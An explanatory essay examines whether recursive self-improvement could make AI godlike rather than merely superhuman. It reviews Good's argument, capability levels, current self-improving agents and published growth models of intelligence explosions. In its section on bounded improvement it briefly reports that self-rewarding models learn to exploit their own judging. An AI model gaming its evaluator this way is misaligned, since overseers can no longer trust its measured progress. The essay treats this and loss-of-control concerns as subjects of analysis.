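# Could a self-improving AI become godlike, or only superhuman?

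## What separates superhuman from godlike?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an artificial intelligence (AI) helps to build a better AI, which then helps to build one that is better still. The British statistician Irving John Good gave the classic argument that this process would carry machines far past human ability. His premises do not show that it would produce a machine that knows almost everything and can do almost anything, although people who repeat his argument today often expect such a machine and sometimes call it godlike.

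### Good's argument

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one far better than the cleverest human at every kind of intellectual work. Because designing machines is intellectual work, such a machine could design better ones than people can, those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humanity needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

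The first step in Good's argument is the strongest. Humans built the machine and the machine designs better than humans, so it should be able to improve on their work, unless their design is already the best possible. The later steps assume that gains do not shrink too quickly from one generation to the next, an assumption Good did not defend. Gains can continue forever and still add up to very little. For example, if each generation adds half as much as the one before, the total never exceeds twice the first gain.

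Good was also modest about how far this process would go. He wrote that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later machines, and he declined to guess what principles they would use. He did mention a god, remarking that man would probably construct "the deus ex machina in his own image", but the phrase (Latin for "god from the machine") comes from the theatre and reads as a joke. In an earlier version of the argument, Good (1962) imagined a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby, then, for a small percentage more in cost, a baby Newton or better. People would educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He expected "an explosive development in science" to follow, which would be a major change but would not require anything close to a god.

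Good thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would exist before the end of the twentieth century, as quoted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* by Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who popularised the term "singularity". The forecast was wrong, which suggests Good underestimated how hard the first machine would be to build, but this doesn't affect his argument about what would happen afterwards.

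Later writers claimed more than Good did. Good compared his machine with any one person, and he did not say how quickly each generation of machines would follow the last. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) describe an intelligence explosion as a chain of events that leads "fairly rapidly" from human-level AI to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole.

### Levels between human and god

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, defines most of the levels between a typical human mind and the theoretical limit of intelligence. The top level comes from the philosophy of religion.

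| Level | What a system at this level can do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman at one task | Beats the best humans at one thing | Exists: AlphaFold, AlphaGo |
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | Matches the median human on most cognitive tasks | Definitions and claims vary |
| Expert level across the board | Matches human experts in a broad range of fields | Hypothetical |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Outperforms large groups of experts at virtually every task | Hypothetical |
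| Universal AI | Achieves the best possible average over all computable tasks | A mathematical ideal that no computer can run |
| Omniscience and omnipotence | Knows every truth; can bring about anything possible | A concept from theology |

The order is rough, because how many things a system can do and how well it does them are different measures. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, beats every human at that task and can do nothing else. Genewein and colleagues point out that current AI models already exceed people in many respects, so the first system to reach the median human level in every area would already be superhuman in many of them. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, calls such abilities "spiky". According to NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away*, he also said that AI systems are "already in many ways superintelligent" at mathematics but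 still fall short in common sense. By the table's definitions, great strength in mathematics alone makes a system superhuman at mathematics but not superintelligent, because superintelligence requires such strength in every area.

Genewein and colleagues compare an artificial superintelligence (ASI) with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, using the technology and textbooks of 2010. That group is roughly the workforce of a large corporation or of an entire specialised research field, and its work amounts to hundreds of thousands of years of skilled labour. An ASI would reliably beat the group in perhaps a tenth of the time or less.

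Human ability grows with human tools, so the comparison limits the experts to the tools of 2010. Otherwise, a group could in principle build an ASI first and then hand it the problem. Genewein and colleagues also considered counting a system as ASI only when adding a large group of humans to it makes practically no difference to its performance. They set this definition aside, partly because it might put the bar much higher, since people who use AI well could keep contributing long after the AI had passed the 2010 experts.

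People use the word "superintelligence" for different amounts of ability. According to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, uses it to mean a system that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. A system could arguably meet that standard by outperforming every individual, yet still be less capable than a whole research field. Max Tegmark, a professor at MIT, gave CBS News the example of an AI smarter than all eight billion people together.

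In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing organisation or individual. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks vastly better, somewhat as a human thinks better than a chimpanzee. Bostrom argued that any one of these could in time develop the technology to create the other two.

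The most obvious advantages of computers are speed and numbers. Genewein and colleagues explain that better hardware can make a program think faster, and that anyone with enough machines can copy it along with everything it has learned. The copies can then pool their experience. Running more copies does not make any one of them cleverer, though a large organisation of them might be far more capable collectively. But a very fast mind, or a very large crowd of ordinary minds, reaches conclusions that a big and patient enough group of humans might also have reached. Having thoughts that no such group could ever have, as a god might, requires a better quality of thinking, and the ease of copying software is not much evidence that an AI could achieve it.

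Universal AI, the top of the scale, is an idealised agent that gets the highest possible average score across all tasks a computer could pose, with simpler tasks counting for more. Real systems can only approach it. Even universal AI is not all-knowing, because it starts out ignorant of its surroundings and has to learn about them by observation.

### Omniscience and omnipotence

Under the standard definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omniscience* sets out, a being is omniscient if it knows every true proposition. Such a being would also know which propositions are false, because "that proposition is false" is itself a truth.

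The main dispute about omniscience is whether it includes knowledge of the future. If there are already truths about what people will freely do tomorrow, an omniscient being knows them today, and some philosophers conclude that nobody can then do otherwise. Peter Geach avoided the problem by holding that there is no future to know apart from present trends and tendencies. Richard Swinburne excludes future free actions from what an omniscient being must know. T. J. Mawson suggests that it would know only the probabilities of different futures. But people who imagine an all-knowing AI usually want it to foresee what its opponents will do, so omniscience in the full sense has to include truths about the future.

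Omnipotence has proved harder to define. Descartes seems to have meant the power to bring about anything, including contradictions. Aquinas and Maimonides thought this incoherent, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omnipotence* gives a short argument for their view. If a being could make a shapeless cube, then a shapeless cube could exist. But a shapeless cube is impossible, so no being could make one. A few philosophers, including Earl Conee, reject this argument because they deny that having the power to do something implies that one could possibly do it. Most discussion now concerns maximal power, meaning power that no possible being could exceed.

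This restriction also helps with the old riddle of whether an omnipotent being can make a stone too heavy for it to move. Answering either yes or no seems to imply that there is something the being cannot do. But if the being is omnipotent by nature, a stone it cannot move is as impossible as the shapeless cube, so being unable to make one is not a weakness. Even a maximally powerful agent also cannot affect the past, for example by making it rain yesterday.

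According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, infinite power of one kind does not make an agent omnipotent. For example, an agent might be able to move a feather into infinitely many positions but be unable to lift a boulder. So even if some measure of machine intelligence grew without limit, the machine might still be unable to do some things. The encyclopedia also describes power as ability plus opportunity, so a being with every possible skill is not omnipotent if its circumstances prevent it from using them. A brilliant program on a computer with no connection to anything else would be in roughly that position.

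Genewein and colleagues state that an ASI would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent. Signals cannot travel faster than light, experiments on living things take time, and some mathematical questions have no general method of solution. These limits rule out a godlike AI but leave almost entirely open how capable a lesser one could become. Genewein and colleagues concede that such limits do not settle whether an ASI could cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain.

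For AI, the useful sense of "godlike" is a little weaker than the theological one. A godlike AI would be so close to omniscient or omnipotent that no human effort or ordinary obstacle could stop it.

### Hogarth's "God-like AI"

The best-known use of "godlike" requires much less. In *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (Financial Times, 2023), Ian Hogarth, an investor who had backed more than fifty AI start-ups, proposed the term "God-like AI" because he thought "AGI" failed to convey how enormous the technology would be. He meant a superintelligent computer that "learns and develops autonomously", understands its environment without supervision, and "can transform the world around it".

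That description doesn't require the machine to know everything or to be unstoppable. Hogarth warned that it could be a force beyond human control and could make the human race obsolete or destroy it, but he didn't make this part of the definition. His term is also broad. A few paragraphs earlier, he had introduced AGI as a system that generates new scientific knowledge and performs any task humans can, but the renamed version is already superintelligent. He also quotes Ke Jie, the Go champion who lost to DeepMind's program in 2017, as saying that it had become "like a god of Go". That ability is limited to a single board game, so it belongs in the first row of the table, beside AlphaFold.

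When a user reposted Hogarth's essay on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that the phrase "God-like AI" was sensational and gave critics an easy target. Another replied that it refers only to the properties people have traditionally associated with gods. This is a fair reading of Hogarth, but the second commenter didn't specify which properties, and that matters a good deal to anyone deciding how worried to be.

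### Four separate questions

Hogarth's definition combines claims about how fast a self-improving AI would get better, how far it would get before it stopped, how much it would know, and how much it could do. Each claim could be true or false independently of the others.

How fast an AI improves doesn't determine how far it will get. It might improve tenfold in a week and then never improve again, or improve slowly for a century and finish far beyond any human group. Muehlhauser and Salamon's "fairly rapidly" is a claim about speed. Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, made a claim about distance in a 2026 post, quoted in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, that warned of losing control to a superintelligence "1,000 times smarter and more capable than humans in every field". His number is hard to interpret because there is no accepted scale on which one mind is a thousand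 times smarter than another.

Knowledge depends on evidence as well as intelligence, so even a superb detective cannot identify a culprit without clues or witnesses. A machine's power depends on access to equipment, materials, money and people willing to act for it, and on having enough time for physical work. An argument that AI will improve quickly therefore settles only the first of the four questions. Showing that AI could become godlike requires a separate argument for each of the other three.

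### Compute and effective compute

Most attempts to quantify speed and distance start from compute, the amount of calculation available to train or run an AI. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic such as a multiplication. (FLOPS, which Hogarth uses, is a measure of speed in operations per second.) The quantities are so large that people describe their growth in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A thousandfold increase is three orders of magnitude.

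A laboratory can also get more out of the chips it already has by improving its algorithms, data and training methods. These gains are called software progress. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, has since fallen by a factor of about three each year. Effective compute is compute multiplied by the gains from software, so a laboratory that triples the efficiency of its software is in much the same position as one that triples its stock of chips.

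Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. Each year, chips deliver about 1.5 times as much compute per dollar, spending on them grows about 2.5-fold, and algorithms improve about threefold. The product is 11.25, which they round down to ten. Each factor is uncertain, and some estimates of the algorithmic factor are twice as high. Ten more years of tenfold growth would multiply effective compute by ten billion. For every copy of an AI running today, that would be enough to run more copies than there are people on Earth.

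Ten billion times more effective compute would not necessarily make any single copy of an AI ten billion times more capable. Genewein and colleagues consider it unsettled how new abilities depend on effective compute. If abilities grow in proportion to effective compute, they will grow exponentially when it does. But if each step in ability takes ten times the effective compute of the last, tenfold growth a year adds one step a year, and a ten-billion-fold increase adds ten steps.

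## How do AI systems improve themselves today?

AI systems already help improve AI. Some rewrite the software around them, and others speed up the programs and chips used to train later models. No system yet designs and trains its own successor, as Good's ultraintelligent machine would. In nearly every case, people still decide what counts as an improvement.

### What an AI can change about itself

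Most leading AI systems run on a large language model, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they normally stay fixed afterwards. Developers then surround the model with a harness, or scaffolding, of instructions, tools, stored notes and the code that controls when the model runs. An agent is a model that works towards a goal inside a harness, taking actions and responding to the results.

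The shallowest kind of self-modification changes only the harness. Because the harness is ordinary text and code, an agent that can program can edit it, for instance by giving itself a better search tool. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 recent papers, calls this the most concrete form of an agent rewriting itself.

A deeper form of self-improvement changes the model's weights. A model can attempt thousands of mathematics problems while a separate program checks the answers, and developers can then train the model on the successful attempts. Some game-playing programs surpassed the best humans at chess and Go by learning from games against themselves. These methods need something outside the model that can tell success from failure. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) explains that without it,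 models often reason worse after revising their own work. Models that train on too much AI-generated text also lose the variety of the original data, a problem researchers call model collapse.

An AI can also improve the algorithms and chips used for training. The AI doing this work stays the same, but the next model costs less to train, so effective compute rises. The deepest change would be an AI designing and training its own successor, choosing the new model's structure and data and which experiments to run. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the AI company Anthropic reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a system that could do all of this without people, and acknowledges that none exists.

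### Proof and experiment

A system that changes itself needs some way to tell whether a change will help. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that could rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for rewrites. It would make a change only after proving mathematically that the change would raise its expected utility, meaning the average score it could expect on its goal. If its assumptions about the world were correct, no change would lower that expected score.

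Almost no useful change comes with a proof that it will help. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent that gains a new tool for running tests. A tool designed for a different setup may confuse the agent. Whether the tool helps depends on the task and the model's training, and the practical way to find out is to try it.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues therefore replaced proof with experiment. Their Darwin Gödel Machine started with a single coding agent, which had a fixed model (Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet), a tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each round, the program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It is most likely to pick high scorers with few offspring, but it can pick any agent. The parent examines the logs of its own attempts at programming tasks, proposes one new feature, and writes that feature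 into its code to create a new agent. The program tests the new agent on ten tasks, and on more if it does well. Any agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks it attempted from SWE-bench, a test of fixing real bugs in open-source software, up from 20.0% for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a coding test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Many of the changes were ones a human engineer might have made, such as letting the agent edit part of a file instead of replacing all of it, or having it make several attempts at a task and pick the best.

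To test whether trial and error alone could explain these gains, Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent wrote every modification. That version improved at first, but its gains soon tapered off. This is fairly good evidence that the improved agents were also better at making improvements, which is what makes the process recursive. Another version kept only the latest working agent, and it did worse because one bad change made later progress harder. In the full system, the line of agents that led to the best one included two drops in score.

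The new harness also helped other models. Running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the best one scored 59.5%. But the gains didn't always carry over to a different test. The best agent from the Polyglot run solved 24.5% of SWE-bench tasks, only a little more than the original 20.0%.

The weights did not change during the experiment, and the agents could not change the rules for choosing parents and testing offspring. Zhang, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the underlying model limits what the agents can achieve. According to Anthropic, newer models have since saturated SWE-bench, so training better models has raised scores further than rewriting the harness did.

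Later systems remove some of these restrictions. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how well all of an agent's descendants perform, because an agent that scores well may still produce descendants that perform poorly. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) mentions Hyperagents, a system that can also edit its own procedure for making modifications.

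### Better algorithms and chips

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, applies a similar evolutionary method to outside problems. It keeps a population of programs, each a possible solution. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that a language model alters some of the better programs, and an evaluator, which the user usually supplies, scores the results. The next round then builds on the programs that scored better.

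One of those problems was how to train Gemini, the family of models that AlphaEvolve runs on. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications, which sped up an important piece of Gemini's code by 23% and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources, and it simplified a circuit in an upcoming AI chip. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes the system as a regular tool for chip design and reports that it found better rules for managing cache memory in two days, a job that had taken people months. All these figures come from Google.

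In the Gemini case, an AI sped up the training of the models that would replace it, but only by 1%. The code it made 23% faster took up only about a twentieth of the total training time. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better algorithms bring a threefold gain each year, and it would take more than a hundred separate 1% savings to match that. Recovering 0.7% of Google's computing capacity is worth a lot of money, but it is a one-off gain that hardly makes the next one easier to find.

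AlphaEvolve needs a lot of human help on some problems. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using the system for mathematical discovery, found that the experts spent many months working out which constraints and scoring rules would lead it to valid solutions. Other problems took much less time to set up. When Google DeepMind tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics, it set up most of the experiments within hours and reported that the system beat the best known solution in 20% of cases.

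### Bounded and open-ended improvement

The Darwin Gödel Machine and AlphaEvolve both optimize for scores that people chose. Chen and colleagues call this bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed, external evaluator. Outsiders can measure its progress, which tends to level off. In open-ended recursive self-improvement, the system would also change the criteria or the mechanism of improvement, with no fixed standard outside it. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers in the survey study the bounded kind.

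A coding agent that passes every test in its benchmark learns nothing more from that benchmark, even if it could still improve. An agent that wrote its own tests could keep going, but it might drift towards easy tests. Chen and colleagues report that models that reward themselves learn to exploit their own judging. They also find that self-improvement works best where the check is most reliable, with formal proof checkers the most reliable and a model's opinion of its own work the least. Even a perfect checker would not determine which problems are worth working on.

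Zhang, Yuan and Zhang use a different test, taken from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It distinguishes weak self-improvement, which makes a system better at its tasks within a fixed framework and runs into diminishing returns, from strong self-improvement, which makes the system better at improving itself. They conclude that no deployed system has convincingly achieved the strong kind. The Darwin Gödel Machine seems to be a borderline case, because its later agents made better modifications than the first one could, but only within a search procedure that people had fixed.

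The survey has an important limitation. As Chen and colleagues note, researchers outside the leading AI companies can see only what those companies publish, and the most advanced work probably happens inside them.

### What the laboratories report

Evidence about automated AI research comes almost entirely from what companies choose to disclose, according to *When AI Builds AI* (January 2026), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Anthropic has disclosed some of the most detailed figures.

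Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude performs. The index uses a scale from the research institute Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL4, which Anthropic calls Claude "leading", the AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* puts the share of work at this level at under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work had reached at least AL3, where the AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and none had reached AL5. Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records, so the figures depend on the company's judgement about whether Claude or a person led each task.

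Anthropic also repeats a test with every new model, in which Claude is given a program that trains a small AI and has to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster, so Claude is now superhuman at this task. But Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it is weak evidence about real training runs. AlphaEvolve's 1% saving on Gemini suggests that code is much harder to speed up when experts have already worked on it.

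Anthropic has also had Claude work on a more open-ended question, whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Success meant closing the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours of work, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

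Claude is weaker at deciding what to do next. Anthropic found 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn, asked Claude to suggest a next step, and had another copy of Claude judge the answers. Mythos Preview's suggestion beat the human's choice 64% of the time. But in 127 moments when the human had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The second result is better evidence of how Claude's judgement compares with a good researcher's, because the first mainly shows that Claude can often improve on a mistake.

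OpenAI made a similar claim in *Research acceleration* (September 2026), saying that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", again by its own measurements. It defines this as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. As with Anthropic's AL4, people still choose the problem.

### How much faster is AI research?

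An AI could lead a quarter of a company's research without making that research much faster, especially if people had to spend a long time checking the results. Measured speed-ups also tend to be smaller when they cover more of the research process. Citing Anthropic's stock-market filing, Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that the company's engineers each added over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions in September. When the increase was eightfold, Anthropic had already said it almost certainly overstated the true gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of its research staff, the median estimate was that AI let them produce about 4 times as much, which Anthropic also thought was somewhat too high.

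By August, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research significantly but had not yet doubled its pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Because the company has a commercial interest in impressive numbers, this modest estimate deserves more weight than the 45-fold increase in code.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has since made a partly independent estimate. It worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewed staff, and saw results from unreleased models. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research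 and development. On that estimate, AI alone would have made progress roughly 1.7 times as fast, which fits Anthropic's August judgement, although the interval allows for a true figure above two.

METR's estimate still relies on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Progress in the earlier period may also have been unusually slow. The published report lacks most of the evidence METR considered most useful, which Anthropic removed, citing confidentiality. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than usual.

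The writer and technologist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), he reads OpenAI's data as showing flat performance on real research tasks. His reading need not contradict METR's findings, because METR studied a different company and used tasks that are easier to check than most research.

Kirgis and colleagues tested open-ended research more directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to judge the results. The agents handled all the engineering, but the authors rejected both papers the agents produced. Two cases can't establish a general rule, but the failure is consistent with Anthropic's own finding that Claude carries out experiments much better than it chooses them.

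People also limit how quickly the agents can work. In a study of its own workforce, Anthropic found that by August 2026, the agents its employees direct were working six times as many hours as the employees. Yet according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, AI agents at the company spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input, such as instructions, decisions and approvals.

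## Can self-improvement feed on itself without limit?

Suppose AI systems took over all the work of improving AI. Each new system would be better at research than the last, but the remaining improvements might be harder to find. Progress would speed up only if research ability grew faster than the difficulty of the research. So AI could keep building better AI forever without an intelligence explosion.

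### Chalmers's premise and Thorstad's objection

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers put forward the assumption that Good's argument depends on. His proportionality thesis holds that any gain in intelligence brings a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligence. If people built a machine a quarter more intelligent than themselves, that machine could build one a quarter more intelligent again. The gains would compound, and after 31 generations intelligence would have grown about a thousandfold. The thesis covers only the size of each step, not how long 31 generations would take.

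Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that Chalmers gave very little evidence for this. Chalmers's main example was Alan Turing, who was somewhat better at design than most people and helped invent the computer, while most people invented nothing comparable. Thorstad replies that this single case comes from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. It is weak evidence about what would happen after many rounds of self-improvement.

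Thorstad also expects a slowdown because research tends to get harder. He compares it to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell by a factor of eighteen. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same decline, because the problems themselves get harder no matter who works on them.

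He is probably right that the problems would get harder, but progress would not necessarily slow. Chips kept improving at roughly the same rate for those four decades because the industry spent far more money and hired far more researchers, drawing both from the rest of the economy. An AI that improved AI would add to its own research workforce, and the extra workers might or might not be enough to make up for the harder problems.

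*Rebooting the Singularity* (Kirk-Giannini and Davidson, 2025), a reply to Thorstad and other critics, separates a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. It argues that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. It also defends the strong version, using evidence from machine learning and a new mathematical model of when very fast growth would occur.

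The weak version is consistent with Thorstad's concession that harder research may not be a great obstacle to going slightly beyond current knowledge. He objects to the claim that growth would continue over many orders of magnitude. A modest burst of progress could be dangerous, but a godlike AI would presumably require that sustained growth.

### The growth equation

A simple equation makes the disagreement more precise. Let A be the capability of an AI system, and suppose that its rate of improvement depends on how capable it already is:

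dA/dt = kA^m

dA/dt is the rate at which A grows, k sets the overall pace, and the exponent m measures the strength of the feedback. Doubling A multiplies its growth rate by 2^m. But the next doubling requires twice as large an increase in A, so it takes 2^(1−m) times as long as the one before. The table shows the results if the first doubling takes a year.

| m | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | Long run |
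|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as long | 75 years | Growth continues, but each doubling takes longer |
| 1 | The same | 10 years | Steady exponential growth |
| 1.5 | 0.71 times as long | 3.3 years | Infinite after about 3.4 years |

When m is 0.5, every system still builds a better one, and there is no limit to how good they can get. But the tenth doubling alone takes almost 23 years.

When m is 1.5, the doublings take 1 year, then 0.71, 0.5, 0.35 and so on, so infinitely many of them fit into about 3.4 years. This is singular growth, meaning growth that would reach infinity at a finite date if the model held. Most of the growth comes at the very end, with the first thousandfold increase taking 3.3 years and the second about 38 days.

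The philosopher Toby Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) treats a model's prediction of infinity by a certain date as a sign that the model must fail before then. This happened with a model of human population growth. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, note that the population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and that the next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. A famous model from 1960, which Thorstad cites, projected an infinite population by 2026. Instead, growth slowed, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

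Still, the acceleration lasted for most of two thousand years and changed the world a great deal. Ord similarly says that a model of singular growth in AI might be accurate for only a short time, yet describe an enormous increase in capability during it.

### Researchers against difficulty

The value of m depends on how research works. Ord starts from a growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

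dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

In this model, L is the number of researchers and δ is their basic productivity. The exponent λ measures how much adding researchers helps. It is at most 1, and usually less because researchers duplicate or hinder one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find.

If the number of researchers stays fixed, m is 1−β. Any positive β then puts m below 1, so each doubling takes longer than the last, as in Thorstad's fishing pond.

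Now suppose that AI does all the research, and let A measure how efficiently its software uses computers. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The research workforce L is therefore C × A, where C is the amount of compute. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If compute stays fixed, m = 1 + λ − β. Progress accelerates when λ is greater than β, meaning that the gain from extra researchers outweighs the effect of rising difficulty.

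Davidson and colleagues express the same condition through r, the returns to software research, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. In Jones's model, A grows at the percentage rate δL^λ A^(−β). For that rate to stay constant while the workforce grows, L^λ and A^β must grow by the same factor, so A must double λ/β times each time L doubles. Therefore r equals λ/β, which is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, and so exactly when m is above 1.

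Just over the threshold, growth accelerates more slowly than the word "explosion" suggests. Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, so r is 1.2 and m is 1.1. Each doubling then takes about 7% less time than the last. If the first takes a year, ten take seven and a half years, compared with ten years without acceleration. The model reaches infinity after about fifteen years, but r may have fallen long before then as the easier improvements ran out.

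Davidson and colleagues collect estimates of r from several kinds of software. The estimates are about 1.4 for training image-recognition programs, 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method for planning and scheduling), and 3.5 for a group of general problem-solving programs. These figures cover only efficiency, which means getting the same result with less compute. Better software also lets AI do new things, which raises r, while a shortage of compute for experiments lowers it. After adjusting for both, Davidson and Houlden give a central estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

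Within that range, progress could either slow down or accelerate. With λ still at 0.6, an r of 0.4 would make each doubling take nearly twice as long as the last, and an r of 3.6 would make each one about a quarter shorter. Davidson and colleagues put the chance that software improvements alone would produce accelerating progress at about 50%, assuming people do nothing to slow them down. They describe their work as a rough research note, and their near-even estimate mostly reflects how little anyone knows about r.

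The history of computer chips looks more encouraging for acceleration than Thorstad suggests. If chips doubled in power every two years between 1971 and 2014, they doubled about 21 times. The eighteenfold fall in productivity means that the research effort needed for each doubling itself doubled only about four times. Chips therefore improved much faster than the research got harder. This gives an r of about 5, roughly what Davidson and colleagues report for chip research before any adjustments. However, the calculation leaves out the physical work and the long time needed to design and make new chips.

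Ord points out that the model describes growth in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence. He considers it something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on becoming more intelligent whenever that was more effective. But nobody has a good model of how that would go.

### Each loop takes time

In the growth equation, each improvement immediately starts to help with the next. In practice, people or AI systems have to design, train and test a new system before it can do any research. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the generation time, and he shows that it matters more than the size of the gains.

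If every loop takes at least a week, an AI can complete at most 52 loops in a year. Each loop adds a finite amount to the AI's capability, so the year's total gain is finite. The same reasoning applies to any minimum loop time, so singular growth is impossible if there is one, however large the gain from each loop.

For example, suppose an AI's capability starts at 1 and each loop adds the square of its current capability. Its capability goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. It grows very quickly but never becomes infinite. The continuous version of this rule, dA/dt = A^2, reaches infinity by the end of the first loop, when the step-by-step version has only reached 2.

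Singular growth is possible when the loops keep getting shorter. Ord proves that it happens if and only if two conditions are met:

- The times of all the loops, added together, come to a finite total.
- The gains from all the loops, added together, grow without limit.

Singular growth does not require bigger gains with each loop. An AI that adds the same amount in every loop will have singular growth if each loop takes half as long as the last. But if the loops take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total time grows without limit, so growth will not be singular however large the gains are.

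The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described an early version of this process in 1985. He imagined AI researchers taking over the job of making computers faster. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the researchers then run twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year. The third takes six months, the fourth three months, and so on:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years

In Solomonoff's series, the first doubling of computer speed takes two years and each later doubling takes half as long as the last, so computers would be infinitely fast after four years. This corresponds to m = 2 in the growth equation. The series leaves out the rising difficulty of research and the cost of new factories, and Ord presents it as an instructive model, not a forecast.

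Now suppose that no doubling can take less than a month. The first five doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, as before. The sixth would have taken about three weeks, but now it takes a month, as does every doubling after it. At the four-year mark, when Solomonoff's computers would be infinitely fast, these are only 64 times as fast as at the start.

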